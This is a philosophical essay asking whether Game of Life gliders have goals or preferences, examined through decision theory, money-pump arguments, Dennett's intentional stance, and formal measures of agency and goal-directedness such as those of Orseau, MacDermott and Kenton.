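Beer's tables contain millions of results showing what a wedge does in different surroundings. It turns back in some and carries on in others, but in none of them could it have done the other thing, so these results are not choices. Similarly, if a shopper buys bread in a shop that sells only bread and milk in a shop that sells only milk, her purchases don't show which she likes more.

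The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that if preferences are only a record of choices, Completeness holds automatically, as long as the agent always has to choose. Most philosophers instead take preferences to be judgements that explain choices. A glider has no preferences on either view, since it doesn't choose between options and, as far as anyone can tell, doesn't judge them. A speaker in *‘Theories of Values’ and ‘Theories of Agents’*, a dialogue about the limits of expected utility theory, complains that people infer an agent's preferences from its actions and then use those preferences to explain the same actions. For a glider, this would mean inferring a preference for moving diagonally from its motion and then using that preference to explain the motion, which the rule of Life already explains completely.

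Even when an agent has real options, its choices can be misleading about its preferences. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, describes the standard notion of preference as a function that takes the state of the agent and the world and returns a decision between two or more choices. He thinks this ignores too much of what happens inside the agent. In one experiment he cites, children can point to a tray of five treats or a tray of two, knowing they will get the other tray. Three-year-olds often point at the five and so get two. An observer who infers their preferences from their choices would conclude that they want fewer treats.

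Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem requires even more choices. Von Neumann and Morgenstern take the probabilities as known, whereas Savage derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences. He separates the states of the world, which the agent can't control, from the outcomes it cares about. An act is a function that gives an outcome for each state. For example, going for a walk without an umbrella gives a comfortable stroll if it stays dry and a miserable one if it rains. If someone would rather win a prize on heads than the same prize on tails, Savage infers that she thinks heads is more likely. With enough preferences of this kind, his axioms yield a unique probability function and a utility function that is unique up to positive affine transformation.

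The agent has to rank every act, including ones that nobody could perform, such as an act that gives a miserable wet stroll whether or not it rains. Beer's results show how far a glider is from doing this. Let the states be the 16,777,216 surroundings and the outcomes be the seventeen results. A wedge gives one outcome for each surrounding, so it corresponds to one act. There are 17 to the power of 16,777,216 possible acts, a number with more than 20 million digits, and Savage's theorem requires a ranking of all of them. The full theorem also requires infinitely many states. The wedge is a shape whose behaviour happens to match one act, not an agent that selected that act over the others.

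Savage also excludes total indifference. His fifth axiom requires at least one act to be strictly better than another, and without it he couldn't infer any beliefs. He calls an event null if, given that event, the agent is indifferent between all acts. Null events are meant to be those the agent is sure won't happen, but for an agent indifferent to everything, every event would be null, even the event that anything happens. An indifferent glider therefore satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms but not Savage's, so the two theorems shouldn't be cited interchangeably.

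### Money pumps

The usual argument for these axioms is that an agent that violates them will throw away something it values. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, imagines a candidate who is offered a full professorship at $5,000. The candidate prefers it to an associate professorship at $5,500, and prefers that to an assistant professorship at $6,000, because the higher posts are more prestigious. But the candidate also prefers the assistant professorship to the full professorship, because it pays $1,000 more. A corrupt dean charges $20 for each exchange of contracts. After three exchanges, each for a contract the candidate prefers, the candidate is back with the first contract and has lost $60.

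A candidate who knows the dean's plan can escape by making the first exchange and refusing the second. Gustafsson therefore changes the order of the offers. The dean first offers to let the candidate keep the full professorship for a small fee, with no further offers. If the candidate refuses, the dean offers the associate post, and if the candidate refuses that too, the assistant post. Reasoning backwards, the candidate would accept the assistant post at the last step, so the second step is really a choice between the associate and assistant posts, and the candidate would take the associate one. The first step is then a choice between the associate post and the full professorship minus the fee. The candidate prefers the full professorship, and so pays to keep a post that refusing all three offers would have kept for free.

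A common claim in AI safety, based on money pumps, is that "coherence theorems" prove an agent will pursue dominated strategies unless it can be represented as maximizing expected utility. A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some way the agent cares about and worse in none. In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley (2023) reviews the theorems people cite and argues that none of them establishes this. The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage are not about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which show how inconsistent degrees of belief lead to sure losses, constrain beliefs but not preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes Completeness and Transitivity.

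Thornley's main target is Completeness. Suppose someone doesn't prefer a Fabergé egg to her long-lost wedding album, or the album to the egg. If she were indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make her prefer it. If it doesn't, she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, where neither option is at least as good as the other. Someone could try to exploit her by offering the egg with a dollar and, if she turns it down, a choice between the album and the egg alone. Her preferences allow her to turn down the first offer and then take the egg alone, which leaves her a dollar worse off than if she had accepted the first offer. But she can avoid this by never taking anything she likes less than an option she has already turned down, so after turning down the egg with a dollar, she takes the album. Thornley argues that, if she knows the offers in advance and her strict preferences are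 transitive, this policy never makes her act against her preferences.

One reply draws on Gustafsson's assumption that what it is rational to do at any point depends only on what one can still reach from there. Options already declined then shouldn't matter, so it is hard to see why she should be bound by the policy once the first offer is gone. Thornley could answer that she needs no such reason, because her preferences permit her to take the album anyway. He also notes that Gustafsson's arguments for the other axioms presuppose Completeness, so if Completeness fails, those arguments fail too.

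Other replies disputed what Thornley had refuted. One commenter on *There are no coherence theorems* thought the post was wrong and that Thornley would have to argue harder against Completeness and against other ways of deriving the axioms from exploitation. Another objected to his definition of a coherence theorem, preferring a looser one on which a theorem only has to link some way of not defeating oneself to some kind of consistency. Several of the theorems on his list do that. This second objection seems right, but it doesn't restore the claim that avoiding dominated strategies is enough to make an agent maximize expected utility.

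This dispute doesn't apply to the glider, because it makes no trades. An experimenter could send it through a cycle of headings indefinitely by repeatedly resetting its surroundings, which looks a little like the dean's scheme. But the candidate accepts each exchange and gives up money they would rather have kept. We can say the glider ends up worse off only if we have already assumed that it has a preference ranking.

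A glider's immunity to money pumps isn't evidence that its preferences are consistent, since a pebble is immune too. We also can't use Thornley's test with the extra dollar to determine whether the glider is indifferent to everything or has no preferences. The test requires a small change that makes an option better by the agent's standard, and no change would do that in either case.

### What behaviour cannot rule out

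The objection to a proof is stronger without the appeal to von Neumann and Morgenstern. Behaviour alone never rules out a utility function because, as AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* points out, any history of behaviour is consistent with one that ranks that history above all others. Collecting more data doesn't help, since Beer's tables are already exhaustive and the function built from them fits every entry.

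Inconsistent choices don't help either if outcomes can be described in any way we like. Someone with Allais's preferences may count getting nothing after turning down a certain $2,400 as a different outcome from simply getting nothing. A utility function that assigns the two outcomes different values can fit both choices. The dean's candidate could similarly distinguish a contract from the same contract obtained after paying a bribe. Gustafsson blocks such moves by treating two outcomes as the same if rationality requires indifference between them. This rule concerns what a rational agent may care about, and we can't infer it from anyone's behaviour. We can at least ask people whether they had the finer distinction in mind, which we can't do with a glider.

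In the discussion of Shah's essay, one critic argued that utility functions over whole histories are irrelevant, because training that scores an AI on later outcomes would remove any preference for going in circles, and natural selection does much the same to animals. Another participant agreed that this was a good reason to expect such systems to care about outcomes, but said it was an additional premise about how the systems came to be. That premise doesn't apply to gliders, since no process trains or selects them for where they end up.

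Nobody can use a glider's behaviour to rule out every utility function. The same is true of a pebble, so the fact that some utility function fits a glider is no evidence that the glider values anything. Choosing among the functions that fit requires a further standard, such as simplicity, and a proof that the glider has no preferences would need a premise about what having a preference requires.

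## Inferring goals from behaviour

Some utility function fits whatever a glider does, so an observer who wants to credit it with a goal needs a reason to prefer one fitting description to the others. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett offered such a reason, arguing that we may describe something as having beliefs and desires to the extent that this helps us predict what it will do. An observer taking what he called the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its position, and expects it to act accordingly. Dennett contrasted this with the physical stance, which relies on the laws of physics and the thing's physical make-up, and the design stance, which relies on what its parts are for. Someone who expects an alarm clock to ring at seven because of how its dial is set is taking the design stance.

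*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses two of Dennett's examples. Newton's laws directly explain why a falling stone follows a parabola, while saying that the stone wants to reach the ground would leave the parabola unexplained. The thermostat is a borderline case, and Dennett thought it was the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. The rule "start heating if the temperature is below the setting" and the goal "keep the temperature close to the setting" are about equally simple and predict much the same behaviour.

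Orseau et al. give the go-playing program AlphaGo as another example. Its policy network plays at a high level even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network is mostly a huge list of arbitrary-looking numbers, whereas "it wants to win at go" is short and lets us predict a lot about how it plays.

### Dennett on the Game of Life

Dennett used the Game of Life in "Real Patterns", a 1991 essay about whether beliefs really exist. He says a black-and-white picture contains a real pattern if the receiver could rebuild the picture from a message shorter than a dot-by-dot list, whether or not anyone has noticed the pattern. He also allows descriptions that get some dots wrong, because a rough description can be worth having if it is short enough.

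Gliders pass this test. A film of a 100-by-100 grid over 300 generations contains three million cells. If the grid contains only a glider, it takes about 14 bits to say where it starts and 4 bits to say which of its sixteen states it is in. Anyone who knows how gliders move can work out the rest. The rule of Life and a list of the five starting cells, about 70 bits long, would also reproduce the film, so treating the pattern as a glider mainly saves computation. To find out where a glider will be after four million generations, we can add a million to each coordinate instead of applying the rule four million times, but this shortcut fails if anything is in the way.

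This is a good reason to say that gliders exist, the question Steinhart left open, but not yet a reason to say that they want anything. Dennett applied the intentional stance to a far larger pattern, a computer built inside Life and programmed to play chess. Nobody could follow all its cells, but a chess player could often predict its moves by working out the best one. The gliders in that example are components, and the chess player doesn't need to know they are there.

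The claim that a glider wants to go south-east leaves out its speed and the changes in its shape along the way. If we add those facts, they predict its path without the supposed desire. The desire does add a new prediction, that a glider that has been turned round should try to resume its course, but Beer's results show that this is false. A short description, that the glider moves one cell diagonally every four generations, is accurate as long as its surroundings are empty. The intentional stance therefore gains us nothing here, which is enough for someone who accepts Dennett's account of goals to conclude that the glider has none.

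### Oesterheld's imaginary chooser

Dennett's informal standard, "helps us predict", leaves a lot to the observer's judgement. Oesterheld (2018), in *Formalizing Preference Utilitarianism in Physical World Models*, tried to turn the idea into a calculation for cellular automata. Preference utilitarianism is the view that we should satisfy everyone's preferences as far as possible. Economic models usually list the agents and their utility functions, but a grid of cells does not, so Oesterheld needed a way to derive them from the cells.

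He considers every structure, meaning any assignment of states to a finite set of cells at a given time. For each structure, he asks how probable it is that a given utility function u belongs to it, where u assigns a number to each complete history of the grid. The answer comes from Bayes' theorem:

```
P(u | structure) = P(structure | u) · P(u) / P(structure)
```

P(u) is the prior probability of u, before anyone looks at the structure. Oesterheld suggests a prior that favours utility functions with short descriptions. In the standard version, each extra bit of description halves the probability. P(structure | u) is the probability that a roughly rational chooser who wanted to maximize u would have put this structure there at that time. P(structure) is the same for every u, so it doesn't affect which u is most probable given the structure.

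Oesterheld first describes u as a hypothesis about the structure's "true intentions", but then says that these do not really exist, since a purely physical world contains only the structure. To give the probability a meaning, he introduces an imaginary chooser and treats "u is the goal of this structure" as equivalent to "maximizing u was the goal of something that chose this structure".

That substitution is questionable. Someone who wants to be rid of mice would choose a mousetrap, so the formula favours the hypothesis that the mousetrap wants to be rid of mice. Most people would say that the owner is the one who wants this. The same problem arises with anything that is useful for a purpose it doesn't have itself.

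The method does handle coincidences well. Oesterheld's example is entropy, which tends to increase regardless of which structures are present. Someone choosing a structure in order to increase entropy would have had little reason to pick one over another, so an increase in entropy around a structure is hardly any evidence that more entropy was the structure's goal.

### Gliders in a three-by-three box

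The calculation can be illustrated with simplified numbers, which are not Oesterheld's. A box of three by three cells can hold 2^9, or 512, patterns. Four of them are gliders heading south-east, one for each phase. Suppose the box contains one of these four. A chooser who wanted a south-east glider in the box would pick each of the four with probability 1/4, and a chooser with a constant utility function, who doesn't care what is in the box, would pick each of the 512 patterns with probability 1/512. The observed pattern is therefore 128 times as likely if the chooser wanted a south-east glider.

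We multiply this by the prior odds. If the goal takes 5 more bits to describe than indifference does, its prior is 32 times lower, and the final odds are 4 to 1 in its favour. If it takes 20 more bits, its prior is about a million times lower, and the final odds are 8,192 to 1 against it. The difference might be about 5 bits in a programming language with a built-in command for gliders, and about 20 in one that can only refer to individual cells. So the choice of language could determine whether this method attributes a goal to the glider.

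Other goals fit the same pattern:

| Supposed goal for the box | Patterns that satisfy it | Evidence against indifference | In bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| This exact pattern | 1 | 512 to 1 | 9 |
| A south-east glider | 4 | 128 to 1 | 7 |
| A glider with any heading | 16 | 32 to 1 | 5 |
| Exactly five live cells | 126 | about 4 to 1 | 2 |

A goal explains the pattern better than indifference only if describing it takes fewer extra bits than the last column shows. Watching for longer adds no evidence, because the chooser picks only the first pattern and the rule of Life determines the rest. The four patterns are the right set only if the chooser wants a glider immediately. If the chooser would accept a south-east glider later, an R-pentomino turned the right way would also work, because it fits in the box and eventually throws off a glider. The evidence for the goal is then weaker, because more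 patterns satisfy it.

Oesterheld wants "meaningless" structures to have constant utility functions, which would make them irrelevant to any decision. This works for a random-looking pattern, because no description much shorter than 9 bits specifies it, so any goal specific to it loses about as much in the prior as it gains from the evidence. It doesn't work for an empty box, because "all cells dead" is a very short description that specifies one pattern in 512. On these numbers, an empty box is a better candidate for having a goal than a glider is. The calculation seems to measure how orderly a pattern is, and many orderly things have no goals.

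Oesterheld anticipated something like this. He says trivial agents with trivial preferences might dominate the comparison between histories, and that this is hard to check because nobody can compute the full formula. The formula sums over all structures and all utility functions, and no program can calculate the prior exactly.

He also treats utility functions as competing hypotheses whose probabilities add up to one, so every structure has a utility function, even if it is a constant one. The method can therefore show that a glider is indifferent, but not that it has no preferences. In a footnote he mentions an alternative that is more like diagnosing diseases, where a patient may have several or none. This would allow a structure to have no utility function.

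### Agents and devices

Oesterheld asks which goal a structure has. Orseau and his co-authors ask whether we should describe it in terms of goals in the first place. They consider a system that receives an input and produces an output at each step, and they compare two ways of explaining the outputs. A device is a direct mapping from inputs to outputs. An agent is a utility function together with a policy that mostly takes the best action for it. Each side of the comparison is a weighted average over many hypotheses:

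```
Md = average probability of the outputs, over all the devices considered
Mg = average probability of the outputs, over all the agents considered

P(agent | behaviour) = Mg / (Md + Mg)
```

This formula starts from even odds. Both Md and Mg take the inputs as given.

To test the idea, Orseau and colleagues built a small grid world with walls and four coloured balloons. A triangle moves through it up, down, left or right. They consider only four goals, each of which is to reach a particular balloon. A device's move depends on its previous move and what is directly in front of it. This gives 24 situations and about 10^14 deterministic devices. Both agents and devices may make mistakes.

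The table gives each explanation a score, the negative natural logarithm of its probability. A lower score means a more probable explanation, and each unit of difference multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

| What the triangle does | Cost as device | Cost as agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
| Takes 66 steps to the blue balloon instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 |
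| Heads for one balloon, then for another | 64.49 | 30.30 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 |

The trip to the magenta balloon favours an agent by about 940 to 1. The roundabout trip to the blue balloon favours an agent even more strongly, because that balloon is hard to reach and a simple device would be unlikely to get there. When the triangle appears to change goals, the result depends on whether the model lets agents occasionally switch goals. The agent's score is 30.30 with switching (lower is better), but 92.14 without it, in which case the device wins.

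The triangle also counts as a device when it follows the walls. Orseau and colleagues comment that it may seem to want to avoid walls, but that this impression fades once we see the rule "when there is a wall in front, turn right". That seems right, but the calculation doesn't show it, because avoiding walls wasn't one of the four goals listed.

The short list of goals matters a great deal for something like a glider. Suppose we treat the glider's four headings as its possible actions, with one action every four generations, and mark a distant cell on each of its four diagonals as a possible goal. The glider then makes 20 moves to the south-east over an otherwise empty grid. If we put this into the formulas for the grid world, we get:

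```
Md = 6 / (21 · 22 · 23)  ≈ 0.00056
Mg ≈ 1 / (4 · 21)        ≈ 0.0119
```

This favours an agent by about 21 to 1. If we change only our list of goals, putting all four marks behind the glider on the diagonal it came from, the same 20 moves favour a device by about 41 million to 1. The first result favours an agent because the formula for devices spreads its probability over every way of responding to an empty cell, while the agent has only four goals to choose from.

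A longer list of devices that gives more weight to simple ones would help, since "keep going" is about as simple as a device can be. In principle, Orseau and colleagues would include every computable device and weight each by the length of its description. But the list would then include a program that takes any goal and works out what an agent with that goal would do. This program has a fixed length, so describing an agent as a device never takes more than a fixed number of extra bits. However long we watch, the evidence can therefore favour the agent description over the device description only by a limited amount. If we also penalise devices for the time they take to run, Orseau and colleagues warn of the opposite problem, that everything may look like an agent. They call the resulting probability subjective and say that it reflects the observer's biases and background knowledge.

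### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) also starts from Dennett, but it measures the degree of goal-directedness instead of sorting systems into two categories. The measure is how much better we can predict a system's decisions by assuming that it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random.

For a single decision with n options, the calculation goes as follows. For each number β, imagine an agent that picks option d with a probability proportional to exp(β · EU(d)), where EU(d) is the expected utility of d. If β is zero, this agent picks at random. As β increases, it picks the best option more and more reliably. Among all policies with the same expected utility, this one is the most random, so it assumes as little as possible beyond how well the agent does. The score is

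```
MEG(π) = max over β of  E[ log P_β(d) − log(1/n) ]
```

where MEG stands for maximum entropy goal-directedness. E is the average over the decisions that the real system makes when it follows its policy π, and P_β(d) is the probability that the imagined agent picks d. With several decisions, one adds up the terms.

In MacDermott and colleagues' example, a mouse stands in a corridor with cheese to its left or right. It goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. If the cheese is worth +1 and missing it is worth −1, the best-fitting β is log 2, at which the model also assigns an 80% probability to going towards the cheese. The average log-probability is −0.50 for this model and −0.69 for random guessing, so the mouse scores 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for two options, and so does one that always runs away from it, because β can be negative. MacDermott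 and colleagues point this out and suggest giving the second mouse's score a minus sign if one would rather count it as negatively goal-directed.

The score provably doesn't change if we rescale the utility function or add a constant to it. It is zero if the system's decisions can't affect the utility. When the utility function is unknown, the method searches a class of functions for the one that gives the highest score.

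They tested the measure in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid in which an agent tries to reach a goal without falling off a cliff, while a wind sometimes pushes it towards the edge. In one experiment, they made a good policy act at random more and more often. Its score on the measure, with respect to the environment's own reward, fell from 2.4 when it acted at random 10% of the time to 0.20 when it did so half the time. In another experiment, they made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four. Reaching an easier goal is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it, and the best policy's score fell from 37.8 for one square to 16.8 for three, then rose slightly to 18.9 for four.

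When MacDermott and colleagues searched for a utility function in this second experiment instead of using the real one, the scores stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always went to the nearest goal squares, so it looked as if it wanted only those, and achieving a narrower goal earns a higher score. The search therefore found a more specific goal than the one that had produced the agent's policy.

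If the next grid is a glider's only option, n is 1 and the glider scores zero for every utility function. If we instead count the four headings as options and define utility as how far south-east the pattern gets, a glider that always goes south-east gets the maximum score, log 4 or about 1.39, for every four generations. It gets the same score if utility is how far north-west it gets, even though it always goes the opposite way. To calculate these scores, an experimenter has to specify what happens when the glider takes another heading, presumably by overwriting it with a glider that has that heading.

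MacDermott and colleagues say that their measure depends heavily on the choice of variables. A utility function about a system's own actions can fit any behaviour, so any deterministic policy would get the maximum score for one. They exclude such functions by measuring goals over other variables, such as the state of the environment. But a system that is strongly directed towards something nobody thought to measure gets a misleadingly low score. They conclude that a lack of evidence doesn't necessarily mean a lack of goal-directedness. A score of zero for a glider would therefore not prove that it has no goals, even by this measure.

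### Preferences and irrationality

All of these methods assume that a system with a goal usually acts in ways that further that goal. People often fail to do this because they procrastinate, forget things and misjudge risks, so anyone who wants to infer what they value must also work out how irrational they are. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that behaviour isn't enough to determine both, even if we prefer simpler explanations.

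"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" splits an agent into a reward function R, which says how good each action is in each state, and a planner p, which takes a reward function and returns a policy. The planner contains all the agent's rationality and bias. An observer who knows the policy π completely wants to find a pair (p, R) with p(R) = π. But every reward function belongs to some such pair, because there is a planner that ignores the reward and always returns π.

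This is unsurprising, and the usual remedy is to prefer simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a description of something. They then point to some very simple pairs:

- The reward is zero everywhere, and the planner returns π regardless.
- The reward is 1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
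- The reward is −1 for doing what π does and 0 for anything else, and the planner takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

Each of these pairs takes only a few more instructions than π. Any pair that produces π contains a way to generate π, so it can't be much simpler than π. These pairs are therefore all close to the simplest possible in any reasonable programming language. *Practical consequences of impossibility of value learning*, an essay on this result, applies these explanations to human beings: we are always fully rational, we are always fully anti-rational, or we don't actually prefer anything to anything.

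The same trick works on a pair (p, R) that correctly describes a person's desires and biases. We can reverse every reward and build a planner that reverses them back before planning. The new pair is only slightly longer and produces the same behaviour, but it describes someone who wants the opposite of what the person wants and is very bad at getting it.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the sensible pair is considerably more complex than the simplest ones. A sensible pair must include the strength of each bias. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, between and within cultures, about what counts as irrational, and sometimes change their minds when questioned.

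One critic replied that the same argument would apply to physics. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and we could construct silly pairs of these too, such as an empty initial state and laws that list everything that ever happens. If nobody thinks this makes simplicity useless in physics, the argument about preferences must be missing something. The critic also pointed out that a sensible pair may be very complex and still be the simplest way to generate a human policy, since the policy comes from a large and messy brain. The silly pairs would then be slightly longer than the sensible one, because they have to contain it or something equivalent.

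This is a fair objection to the conjecture that sensible pairs are much more complex, but it is weaker against the argument from the reversed pair. The reversal may add a few bits of complexity, but switching to another programming language could remove such a small difference. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* makes the related point that in physics, no data can change the relative probability of two theories that make identical predictions. This is harmless for prediction, since we can use either theory. But someone who wants to help a person will do opposite things depending on whether they choose R or its reverse.

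A glider's policy is so short that all of these explanations of it are short too: it wants nothing and moves anyway, it wants to do exactly what it does, or it wants to do anything else and always fails. Most people would pick the first. But if they pick it because zero is a simple reward function, the same reasoning would show that humans value nothing, since the corresponding explanation of a human is also close to the simplest. To separate the two cases, we need what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which are assumptions about rewards or planners that we can't learn from observation alone.

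### Whether there is anything to infer

A commenter objected to Armstrong and Mindermann that simplicity might still distinguish a physical person who competently pursues a good outcome from one who incompetently pursues a bad one. Their proof concerns abstract pairs, whereas a brain has parts that we can examine. In reply, *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* argues that preferences are an interpretation we choose for some purpose, not a fact about the world. People instinctively interpret one another in much the same way, and this agreement makes the interpretation feel natural and intrinsic to the world.

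If that is right, gliders differ from people partly in how we respond to them. Richard Guy said his glider was walking, but nobody has a settled instinct about what it was walking towards. Dennett held a milder version of this view. He accepted that two observers might attribute different beliefs to the same person and predict equally well, with no deeper fact to decide between them, but he still thought the patterns behind their predictions were real. His position seems better for Life, where we can calculate how much a description saves once we have fixed a language to write it in.

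Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. On their view, a score measures how well a formal model fits a system, not a property of the system alone. Several of their arguments use variants of MacDermott and colleagues' mouse example. If there is no cheese, wandering at random is as good a way of getting it as any other. If we replace the cheese with a black hole that will swallow the mouse whichever way it goes, whether the mouse's choices affect its utility depends on how we set up the model.

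They admit that the measure may already handle cases where the system has no influence, since it scores them zero. They also discuss a method that Tom Everitt and others proposed in 2025, which estimates what a system is capable of and then measures how close it comes to the best it could do. This separates a lack of ability from a lack of will. It wouldn't help with a glider, though, because a glider has no alternatives and so trivially does the best it can for every goal.

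Rajcic and Søgaard's argument about the content of goals is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, or any cheese, or to stop being hungry, or to keep the cheese from another mouse. We can test some of these possibilities by changing the maze, but every test leaves finer distinctions unresolved. We can at least swap the cheese for something else and see whether the mouse loses interest, whereas a glider has no equivalent object for us to swap.

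Rajcic and Søgaard are also sceptical about finding goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. They suggest this is because many different sets of weights can implement the same goal, though they concede that the classifiers may be at fault. The classifiers' failure on two artificial tasks is only weak evidence that a network's goals cannot be read from its weights.

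They propose that researchers stop trying to detect goals and instead simulate systems in realistic surroundings, watching for features such as persistence without assuming any mental states. For an AI system, this could reveal dangerous behaviour that nobody had predicted. Beer has already done the simulations for gliders, and people on both sides of the debate about gliders' values agree on his results.

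## Looking for goals in causal structure

Beer's results already cover everything a glider can do in response to the cells next to it, so more observation is unlikely to show whether it has a goal. The person who doubted that anyone could prove gliders have no values suggested looking at the glider's actual causal structure instead. This would help only if two things can behave alike and still differ in some way that matters, and the standard argument for that is about intelligence, not values.

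### Block's conversation machine

In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block defends what he calls psychologism, the view that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the information processing that produces it. This view implies that two systems could behave alike in every situation, including situations that never arise, even though only one of them is intelligent.

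Block's example is a machine that holds typed conversations. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation up to a certain length. When someone types a sentence, the machine finds a conversation on the list that starts with it and prints the next line. At each later turn, it does the same with a conversation that matches everything typed so far. Even if a person could say only 100 different things at each turn, ten turns would allow 100^10, or 10^20, different conversations, so nobody could build the machine. Block only needs it to be possible in principle. The machine would answer as sensibly as an intelligent person, but it only looks things up, so he concludes that it isn't intelligent. He claims that this kind of internal structure doesn't produce intelligence, not that only one kind can.

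Functionalists define a mental state by its typical causes and effects, including its effects on other mental states. For example, a belief that it is raining combines with a desire to stay dry to produce an intention to take an umbrella. Functionalists can agree with Block that his machine is not intelligent, because it only keeps track of its place in a list and has no states that combine in this way. His argument challenges those who define intelligence by behaviour alone.

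Hanoch Ben-Yami, in *Behaviorism and psychologism*, agrees that the machine isn't intelligent, but he attributes this to its linguistic behaviour rather than its internal processing. The machine gives only the answers its programmers told it to give, like a man wooing someone with poetry that a friend is whispering to him. But to discover that the man is reciting, we have to find out where his words come from. So Ben-Yami's reply still gives us a reason to investigate causes, though perhaps not causes inside the machine.

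Another of Block's examples is a problem for functionalists themselves. Suppose each person in China does the job of one neuron, communicating with the others by radio, and together they control a body. The system might have the same functional organization as a brain, but many people doubt that it would have experiences. If they are right, a causal-structure test could show that something has preferences without showing whether it feels anything.

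Block's distinction also applies to patterns in Life. Two vast patterns could make the same chess moves, one by comparing possible moves and the other by consulting a stored table. A glider does neither, since Beer's tables record what the rule of Life does to it and aren't stored in its cells. Block also points out that ordinary descriptions of behaviour often assume a mental cause. The motions we call a throw could be a dance to shake off ants if they had a different cause. When Richard Guy said that his glider was walking, he too was describing more than the motion of the cells.

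### Agents that would act differently

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adopt a different policy if its actions had different effects. By this definition, doing something well isn't enough to make a system an agent. The paper gives the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe. The rock is very good at stopping the flow of water, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

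They illustrate the definition with a mouse in the middle of three squares. It can go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise on the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. If it chooses left, its chance is 0.3. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese on the left nine times out of ten, the mouse will choose left once it has had enough trials to notice. It will also choose left if the cheese is still usually on the right but the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually slides the wrong way.

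Kenton and colleagues' model has three ordinary variables: the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a matching "mechanism" variable that determines how it comes about. These are the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness of the ice and the usual location of the cheese. An experimenter who moves the mouse by hand in one trial changes only an ordinary variable, and the mouse has no chance to adapt. To change a mechanism, the experimenter makes the same change in every trial, so that the mouse can learn about it.

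The test for a decision then has three steps:

1. Change the mechanism of some other variable, holding everything fixed except the decision rule, and see whether the decision rule changes.
2. Do this again after cutting that variable off from its effects. If the decision rule still changes, the system cares about the variable for its own sake.
3. Do it again after cutting the decision off from its effects. If the decision rule still changes, it wasn't changing because of the decision's consequences, so the change doesn't count.

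Getting the cheese passes the test. It has no further effects in the model, so step 2 makes no difference. The mouse also has no reason to respond to the cheese's location if its choice no longer affects where it ends up. Position fails at step 2, because the mouse stops responding to the ice once its position has no effect on whether it gets the cheese. The procedure therefore identifies getting the cheese as the goal and position as a means to it.

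Kenton and colleagues prove that their procedure identifies all the decisions and goals correctly under five assumptions, including that agents always respond optimally and never switch between equally good decision rules for no reason. When two agents share a goal, the procedure can wrongly attribute all their decisions to a single agent, as it does in an example where a human and a robot both serve the human's preferences.

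### A glider heading for an eater

To apply the test to a glider, we can treat its course as the decision and its survival for the next 100 generations as the outcome. In one run the path is clear, and in another an eater on it is positioned to destroy the glider. The glider follows the same course in both runs, even though the outcome is different.

The test requires that the system can respond to the change, and nothing from a motionless eater reaches the glider until they are almost touching, so one might object that the glider had no way of finding out about the eater. The mouse learns about changes from repeated trials. But if we sent a thousand gliders into the eater one after another, they would all do the same thing, since each starts with the same five cells and nothing carries over from earlier runs. A few live cells placed in the glider's path as a warning might turn it, but they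 would turn it in the same way if there were no eater.

We can make a glider behave differently by changing the rule of Life. Suppose live cells needed exactly three live neighbours to survive, instead of two or three. In the first step of the opening diagram, the cell at the right end of the row of three would then also die, and there would be no glider in the next generation. This is a response to a change in how the world works, but it would happen even if the glider's course had no effect on anything, so step 3 excludes it. The same rule governs a glider and everything around it, whereas the mouse's decision rule is separate from the slipperiness of the ice.

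The result is different if an engineer placed the glider. Suppose she wants it to reach a distant target and learns that someone has put an eater on its path. She will start the glider on another diagonal or remove the eater first. The system made up of the glider and the engineer adapts to the change, so it passes the test.

Kenton and colleagues accept results like this. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, an existing thermostat still switches it on when the room is cold, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would cool the room, so the thermostat together with the process that created it is an agent. Similarly, they say that in reinforcement learning the training process is, in general, an agent, but the policy it produces isn't, because the policy stops adapting after training. They consider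 it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them.

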